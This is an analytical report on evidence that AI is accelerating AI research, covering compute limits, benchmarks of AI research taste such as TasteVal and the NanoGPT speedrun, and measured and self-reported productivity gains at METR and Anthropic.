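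Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a training run of typical size in 2023, the methods they considered had raised efficiency about 3,360-fold since 2012:

| Advance | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Methods that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |

For a very small training run, the total gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold.

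This weakens Davidson's argument. He took the past decade's steady algorithmic progress as a sign that researchers did not need more near-frontier experiments, but much of that progress may have come from running a few good methods at ever larger scales.

The measured rate of progress can depend on which older method researchers use for comparison. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network at a time, makes a transformer about twice as efficient at any size. If a company trains a larger model of this kind every year, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because transformers gain more from scale, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend to a company with fixed hardware would be counting gains that depend on larger training runs.

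A shortage of compute could also prevent researchers from discovering such methods. An idea that works very well at full scale may look mediocre in a small test, or even worse than the method it should replace. A better AI researcher might predict which ideas will improve with scale, but the company would still need some large runs to check.

The evidence has important limits. The largest model in the main experiments had only 29 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. Better settings for the larger LSTMs might have narrowed the gap with the transformer. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of the progress from reinforcement learning.

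Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Companies expected to train ever larger models, so they had reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do. If so, an explosion on fixed hardware would still be possible, but past progress would be a poor guide to its speed, because nobody knows how many such methods exist.

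### How fast the supply of chips is growing

Companies are adding chips quickly, whereas the argument that compute caps the speed-up usually assumes a fixed amount of compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before a new generation of chips.

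In the CES formula, the cap rises in proportion to compute. With ρ at −0.2, 2.5 times as much experiment compute raises the cap from 32 to 80 times today's pace. A cap that is fixed for a given amount of hardware can therefore rise in practice, but only as fast as factories and construction allow more hardware to be added.

Leading AI companies can, for a while, increase their computing power faster than the world's total supply grows, because they probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But companies cannot do this indefinitely, and spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

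More chips do not necessarily mean more near-frontier experiments. If a company's total compute triples in a year and its largest training run grows fourfold, it can run a quarter fewer experiments at a given fraction of that run's size. The company could avoid this by letting its largest runs grow more slowly, but then its progress from training compute would be slower.

### An experiment on labour and compute

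A company could measure the effect of a compute shortage directly by giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and experiment compute, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. Random assignment would remove a major weakness of the evidence from company budgets, where compute, wages, staff and model size changed together.

In the simplest design, one group of teams would work with its usual resources, a second would get more labour, a third more compute, and a fourth more of both. At the end, the company would train models with each team's methods and compare how much compute they needed to reach the same capability. Compute would be a real bottleneck if extra labour helped only the teams that also had extra compute, and less of one if extra labour helped a lot by itself.

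The amounts would have to vary a great deal, because doubling the labour would raise research output 1.41-fold under Cobb–Douglas and 1.38-fold with ρ at −0.4, a difference too small to detect among a few teams. A hundred times the labour would raise output 10-fold and 3.9-fold respectively. A company couldn't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute.

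They also suggest an even cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help to estimate how much each input matters today, but they would provide little evidence about a cap, because the formulas barely differ at twice the labour.

If AI agents stopped making progress in a trial, researchers could still blame a shortage of chips when the agents were simply too weak. METR gave agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their progress with the cost of human improvements. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. That money covered both experiments and running the agents, and Cunningham and colleagues attribute the plateau to agents running out of easy improvements.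 Companies would have to repeat such a trial as their models improved.

They would also have to test the winning methods in large training runs, since Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that rankings from small models can be misleading. These tests are the most expensive part, and only a few companies have the chips for them. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials of their own.

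## Whether AI can choose good research directions

When chips are scarcer, progress depends more on which experiments a company runs. If AI codes well but can't tell a promising idea from a poor one, people have to choose the experiments, and research can go no faster than they choose. Cunningham and colleagues give "lack of taste" as an example of a gap in AI's abilities that would make human labour the bottleneck. If AI also learns to choose well, AI research will no longer need any large human input.

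A METR assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies found no sign that, in early 2026, any of the companies let agents decide what to research or how to spend the budget (cited in Kanke, 2026, *rTaste*).

### Designing experiments for a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured how well AI designs experiments once someone else has chosen the problem. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, kept secret so that models could not have seen solutions in training. The paper also published an example task that was not among the eight. In this example, the researcher receives about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, including German and Zulu, and selects 500 million of them. The score depends on how well a small model trained on that selection predicts good text in all nine languages.

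The model under test describes an experiment in words, a coding agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) runs it and reports the results, and the model chooses what to try next. Because the model never writes experiment code, the test separates research taste from programming skill. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and at most 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts used the same coding agent and had the same time limits. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

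The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier on that task is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, six times on each task. These are some of the averages:

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
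| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Opus 5.5 therefore used experiment compute more than twice as efficiently as the best experts. Each attempt cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since (95% interval: 1.7 to 5 months).

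The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. Measured against the expert's final score, and ignoring chip time, it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Both trends can hold because later experiments on a task usually add less than earlier ones. Suppose an expert gets 95% of their final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that gets the full score in 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, although its result is only about 5% better than the expert's after the same 20 hours. The three-month doubling is good evidence that AI wastes less and less chip time, but much weaker evidence that it can find results experts would miss.

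Savings in chip time still matter a great deal for forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate of improvement they measured into the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters. The share of simulations in which better taste alone keeps progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that the parts of taste they didn't measure improve equally fast.

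They also added better experiment design to Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the condition holds for most of the plausible range of the return to researcher quality, an uncertain input. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, the condition holds only in the upper half of that range, and it fails across the whole range once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The forecasts therefore depend on whether AI can also do the parts of the job that TasteVal leaves out.

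### Vague goals and new ideas

The most important thing the tasks leave out is choosing the problem. They also last days instead of months, need only one chip, and have a quick and reliable score to aim for, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure of progress.

To see how much the clear score helped, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks so that the model did not know how they would score its work. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts never attempted the vaguer versions and might have done worse on them too.

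Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real score poorly. The two models lost a similar proportion of their efficiency, so the results show no sign that AI is improving more slowly at tasks with vague goals, though a comparison of two models on four tasks could easily miss a difference.

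The transcripts show that Fable 5.1 had a weakness in interpreting results. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea halfway.

AI could skip some experiments if it could predict their results, but its predictions are improving only gradually. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the current trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

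None of the models came up with a fundamentally new method. Claude Fable 5.0 compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. Most of the weaker submissions tuned a known recipe, while most of the stronger ones combined known methods. Some of the newer models also altered a method's structure. No submission contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts.

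However, the experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% altered one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to improve results, so the test can't show whether people are better than AI at finding one. Anthropic argues that such ideas matter less than people think, because advances like the transformer come years apart and most progress in between is incremental. That argument supports expecting AI to speed up research within the current framework, but not expecting it to find the next framework.

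### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. People and AI agents work on the same problem, so their contributions can be compared. METR (2026), in *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, classified the human and AI contributions in April. Jaffe and Sherburn cite this work when they describe AI's progress on their own tasks as "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning that models have got better at tuning settings and adapting existing methods, while deeper optimisation would require novel ideas.

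People have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in 82 documented steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work. Most of that time went into ideas that failed, so a researcher who could recognise bad ideas in advance would save most of it.

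Agents with poor research taste can also succeed by trying far more ideas. In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect let agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work for two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model during training) and related settings. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that both beat the human baseline of 2,990 training steps, and that Opus 4.7 set the record at 2,930, a 2% improvement. The agents needed about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time, roughly 350 times the limit for a TasteVal attempt.

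Newer models have done much better than older ones. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and a human record of 2,600 steps, while Opus 4.8 closed 39%.

METR (2026), in *Expenditure horizon*, warns that contributions like these are hard to compare with human effort, and that people mostly report successes. The speedrun's goal is also fixed in advance, so participants don't have to decide whether training a small model faster is worth doing.

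### Work that tests cannot fully judge

In ordinary programming, work that passes the tests is not always good. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined code by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. Four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI contributions and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automated tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

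Many rejections were for functional errors rather than style, meaning the agents had not fixed the underlying problem. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on AI's ability, since a human developer would have received comments and revised the code. The agents are also at least a year old, so newer models may do much better.

Anthropic's figures for May 2026 look more favourable. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time, up from 26% six months earlier. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. The newest model included was Claude Opus 4.7.

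Another Claude model made that judgement, and it could overlook the kinds of faults the maintainers caught. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures how well Claude solves vague problems that an engineer has already decided are worth solving. Anthropic itself says Claude remains well behind people at choosing goals.

Anthropic has also tested smaller judgements within a project. It found 129 moments in research sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher took an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

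Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so these scores do not mean that Claude chooses better than they do. The increase in scores from model to model is more informative, because every model was tested on the same moments. But there were only 129 moments, so each percentage could be off by about 8 points through chance alone.

### Rating ideas before and after the experiment

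In a study first released in 2024, Si and colleagues asked experts to compare research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The experts rated the AI's ideas as more novel. In a follow-up released in 2025, researchers carried out ideas from the first study, and the AI's advantage disappeared, as Kanke recounts. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to what AI can do now, but it is still a good reason to distrust ratings of ideas that nobody has tried.

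To avoid the cost of running experiments, two later benchmarks used other signs of quality. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly, though the researchers suspected that citations were a flawed measure. In August 2026 Anthropic released TASTE, which contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and tests whether models can tell which proposal in each pair experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, while Kanke describes AI judges as little better than chance. But agreement with experts is a doubtful test of taste, as the history of the TEA laser showed.

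In his own study, from October 2026, Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. From each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would reach a threshold the model had set, and ranked them by how worthwhile it thought they were. The models included Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, two of the strongest on TasteVal, as well as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

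The auditors and novelty judges rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a way reviewers did not consider obvious. About 5% of all completed experiments opened a new direction. On one paper, the four larger models all proposed the same check first, whether they worked alone or as a team.

The models were less good at choosing between their ideas. In 38% of cases, their first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had written first worked about as well. The model's choice did better by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15. The experiments they wrote first were usually the more obvious ones.

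These results probably understate what the models can do. The models were told that every experiment would run, so they had little reason to put effort into the ranking. The study also had no human comparison, and people might not rank their own ideas much better. AI models judged the value of the results, and these judges could share the preferences of the models that proposed the experiments. The auditors, like the proposing models, tended to rank obvious experiments higher.

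### Whether the skill carries over

The evidence so far suggests that skill at checkable tasks carries over to some kinds of judgement, but not yet measurably to choosing directions. AI has become much better at deciding what to try next on a problem with a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn think this may be a by-product of general improvement, because companies may not yet train models for it directly. If so, other parts of taste could improve in the same way. Yet when models including Opus 5.5, which beat the experts on TasteVal, ranked their own ideas, Kanke could not show that the rankings were better than the order in which the models had written the ideas.

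One of the developers of *TASTE* doubts that training on a single hard-to-check benchmark carries over well to others, arguing that models would otherwise probably already be much stronger in general. This evidence is indirect and concerns past training methods, but it is a reason not to treat a rising score on one benchmark as a measure of taste as a whole.

In a better test, the result would depend on which research directions the agent chose. Kanke suggests giving an agent a fixed research budget to divide among its own ideas, letting it change course after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison. To cover the choices that matter most at an AI company, the test would have to last months and begin with a broad aim, such as making models learn from less data, rather than a particular problem. The same coding agents should carry out the work for both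 sides, so that only the choices differ.

As in the proposed trial of labour and compute, the company would have to check the winning methods in a large training run and repeat the test with newer models. If models that do better on TasteVal also choose more productive directions, the three-month doubling on TasteVal would be a reasonable guide to how soon AI could take over choosing them. If their choices hardly improve, human judgement would continue to limit the pace of research even as AI makes each experiment more efficient.

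## How much faster AI makes researchers today

AI can speed up the people who choose research directions even if it is poor at choosing them itself. Estimates of this labour uplift range from below 1, meaning AI slowed people down, to about 12.

| Evidence | Period | People | Estimate (1 = no effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First randomised trial | February–June 2025 | 16 open-source developers | 0.84 |
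| Second randomised trial | From August 2025 | 57 open-source developers | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Coding-agent transcripts | January 2026 | 7 METR staff | 1.5 to 13 (upper bound) |
| Survey on the value of work | February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 1.4 to 2 |
| Survey on the speed of work | February–April 2026 | The same 349 | 3 |
| Staff poll | March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | 4 |
| Amount of code merged | April–June 2026 | Anthropic contributors | About 2.5 |
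| Informal self-reports | Autumn 2026 | Anthropic staff | About 12 |

Some of this spread reflects real differences in how much AI helps, because AI improved enormously between early 2025 and autumn 2026 and Anthropic's staff use models that nobody else has yet. But estimates from the same few months also disagree, mostly because they measure different things.

### Two trials with software developers

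For its 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large jobs into pieces that would take an hour or two, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. Hard tasks were equally likely to end up in either group, so a consistent difference in time would be due to AI.

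In a trial with developers, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Forecasts before the trial ranged from a 24% to a 40% speedup. Even after finishing, the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, according to *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, a Complex Systems podcast interview with one of the researchers.

The slowdown is weak evidence about today's AI, because the developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and few had much practice with coding agents. The developers also misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which matters more now because most later estimates of uplift depend on people judging their own productivity.

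METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, so they worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

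Becker and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. With AI, the ten tasks take 14.8 hours instead of 20, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the two tasks where AI saves the most time out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of only 10%.

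METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR (2026) notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, who most resemble the staff of AI companies.

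### What people say about their own work

METR tried to improve on earlier surveys by asking technical workers about both the speed and the value of their work. The median reported speedup from AI was 3x, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording of the question.

AI can make a researcher four times as fast at the work they do while only doubling the value of what they produce. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on their main project, where AI doubles their speed, so they do what would have taken 40 hours without it. In the other 20 hours, they use AI to build charts and tools that would have taken 120 hours. The whole week's work would have taken 160 hours without AI, so the researcher seems four times as fast. But without AI, nobody would have spent 120 hours on the charts and tools. If those are worth only as much as 40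 hours of unaided work on the main project, the week's output is worth 80 hours of unaided work, twice what the researcher would have produced without AI.

Value is closer to what forecasters need, but people find it harder to judge. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to do equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. METR designed the two questions to give matching answers, but the answers differed. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about participants' mistaken beliefs in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, though they may have overcorrected.

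The sample may also be unrepresentative. METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and many other respondents came from its staff's professional networks.

Anthropic's staff reported larger gains. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded extra charts and tools. But it thinks many respondents may not have considered such subtleties, and expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys imagine repeating, without AI, everything they did with it, as in the 160-hour calculation.

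In May 2026 METR published a more formal criticism of an earlier Anthropic survey. Anthropic had used the survey in its February risk report, where it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor and people are bad at estimating such effects. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It added that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

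The sample size alone was a serious weakness. Sixteen staff estimated their productivity gains from Opus 4.6 at between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152%. Without the highest answer, the mean would have been about 115%. The March poll of 130 people had much less of this problem, but a larger sample does not correct an error that most respondents share.

By autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). These reports are weaker evidence than the March poll because they have no published question or sample. Cotra finds that they fit the uplift of roughly 10 that she infers from Anthropic's overall acceleration, although she calls that inference very uncertain.

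The increase from 4 to 12 could be informative even if both numbers are too high. If staff always doubled the true figure, the real uplift would have risen from 2 to 6. But the exaggeration may grow as agents get cheaper to use, because people give them more work that they would never have done by hand, which can widen the gap between the gain in speed and the gain in value.

### Transcripts as an upper bound

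Records of people's work with AI avoid some of the problems of memory and self-assessment. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January. Amy Deng, who ran the study, had an AI model read a summary of each transcript and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. She estimated how long the person had spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message.

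If the AI judge estimates that the work would take eight hours unaided, and the person typed messages in 12 ten-minute periods, or two hours in total, the time saving is fourfold. The seven people's average savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true uplift. People use Claude Code where they expect it to help, so the transcripts leave out much of the working day. Someone who spends four hours coding at four times their normal speed and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a 2.5-fold gain overall. The figures also include tasks that people would not have done without AI. These made up nearly half of the estimated unaided time for eight pieces of finished work that one staff member checked. The AI judge also tended to estimate longer times than people did in the 34 cases Deng used to test it.

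Epoch AI treats its estimates of time saved as an upper bound for a similar reason. Without AI, engineers would build less or build something different, rather than produce the same output by hand.

The transcripts also suggest that METR's trials missed the uplift from running agents in parallel. The person with the largest time savings averaged more than two main agents running at once, whereas the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Developers in the trials completed tasks one at a time. But the tasks that people run in parallel may be less valuable, so higher time savings from parallel work need not mean a higher uplift.

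Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, used company records to follow the same employees over time. These employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase in output per person did not come only from hiring more productive people. But the tools may not have caused the whole rise, because they were not assigned at random and employees may have adopted them when they had more work that suited AI. Attention had also become a limit, since even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

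### From eight times the code to an uplift above 2

Kwa estimates uplift from what people produced instead of what they believe. His starting point is the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day. He assumes that a line of the new code is as useful as a line of the old, and that AI helps only with coding. The simplest version of his model is

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β),

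where β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Extra code may be nearly useless without more thinking, reading and discussion to go with it, so Kwa repeats the calculation with the CES function. This function allows coding and other work to be better or worse substitutes for each other. For each elasticity of substitution, he calculates how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code.

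| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When the elasticity is low, extra code adds little, so researchers move their time to other work. To still produce eight times as much code, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, which frees a great deal of time. When the elasticity is high, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code. The two effects almost cancel out, so the uplift stays close to 2.8.

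This is partly luck, because the effects cancel most exactly when code output has risen by a factor of e², about 7.4, which is close to 8. If the figure for code were very different, the answer would depend much more on the elasticity.

Kwa also considers that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. Under his assumptions about the difference, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5. The true figure could be higher, since AI also helps with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simple model would give 3.2 instead of 2.8.

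The weakest assumption is that each line of the new code is as useful as a line of the old. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the middle of that range, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is around 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because code per person went from 2.5 to 8 times its old level after AI was already writing most of it.

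People may also use AI to write code of little value, or spend more time coding because they enjoy it. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, thinks wordiness and low-value code could together reduce the real increase to about 2.5-fold. The simple model would then give an uplift of only 1.6. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one measure.

The result also depends on the share of researchers' time that coding used to take. If it was less than a third, the simple model gives an uplift below 2 even when all the code is as useful as before. Kwa says he is very unsure of this share and that a fuller analysis should vary it. His argument makes an uplift above 2 likely at Anthropic by mid-2026, but it doesn't support a figure as high as 4.

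### Greenblatt's doubts about the fourfold gain

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that Anthropic's fourfold figure, taken literally, would mean AI was as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings, reading and thinking, in each hour. He considered that very unlikely and guessed that the true figure was about 1.55 times.

One reason was that staff could have interpreted the question differently and estimated how much longer their current tasks would take without AI, or how many extra colleagues AI was worth. Having four times as many employees is much less useful than having the same employees work four times as fast. Greenblatt also believed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4.

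A literal fourfold uplift would also have sped up progress a lot. In Greenblatt's rough model, software speed-up equals labour uplift to the power of 0.55, and software accounts for two-thirds of AI progress, so an uplift of 4 makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. At the time, Anthropic said AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress. If Greenblatt had believed the fourfold figure, he would have expected an Automated Coder in about 1.3 years instead of four.

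Later evidence supports his doubts about the survey more than it supports his own estimate of 1.55. METR's survey the next month confirmed that people report much larger gains in speed than in value, and Anthropic has since said that 4 was probably somewhat too high for March. But Kwa's estimate for the following quarter is 2.5, well above 1.55.

Progress also sped up more than Greenblatt had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. If AI caused all of that speed-up, Greenblatt's formula implies a labour uplift of about 2.8. This suggests that 1.55 was too low by September, and that a literal fourfold uplift was much closer than Greenblatt had thought. It does not show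 that the uplift was already 4 in March, because Opus 5.5 and the internal models in September were much stronger than Mythos Preview.

### How to measure uplift better

A better survey would ask a more precise question. METR recommends asking about value, and asking managers or people who study productivity, because they may judge the gains more objectively than the employees themselves. Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand the different definitions of uplift, even if they are not a representative sample. He also wants companies to publish the exact wording of the question and how long people spent answering it.

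Surveys could also give people a reason to answer carefully. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but nobody had to pay. METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly and compare their predictions with what they report later. In March 2026, the median respondent predicted that a year later AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5.

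New trials would have to address people's reluctance to work without AI. Becker and colleagues propose shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks so that nobody can hold back the tasks best suited to AI. They also consider assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI, though even more people might refuse to take part. An AI company could instead withhold only its newest model from a random group of staff. More people would probably agree to that, and the company would learn how much each new model adds, but not how much AI helps in total.

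The trial should let participants run several agents at once, as they do in normal work, and should measure more than how long their tasks take. For researchers, the most useful outcome to measure would be the quality of the methods they develop, which a company could judge by how much training compute those methods save.

Companies could improve existing estimates without running a trial. For example, Kwa's calculation would be much firmer if Anthropic published how its researchers divide their time and how much code they now need for a given function. But companies have commercial reasons to keep such data private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic said the evidence it removed from METR's November report could help other developers. Survey answers reveal less about a company's methods, and both METR and Greenblatt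 would like outsiders to run the same survey at several AI companies.

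## Whether AI progress has already sped up, and why

Faster researchers do not necessarily produce better models sooner, so METR examined the models themselves. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

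Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results.

### The measured acceleration

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and includes unreleased Anthropic models. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026), a reader who refitted the assessment's main chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the new rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15.

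The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 if METR changes other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, which is an example of Lewis's objection to the ECI.

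When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, so 1.9 may overstate the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case comparisons on those benchmarks understate its progress.

If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to its normal pace would also look like an acceleration. METR based its judgement of "about twice as fast" on more than the index, but most of the other evidence is secret.

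### A faster pace or a single jump

The scores of Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a less dramatic explanation, that they jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and otherwise rose at the usual pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9.

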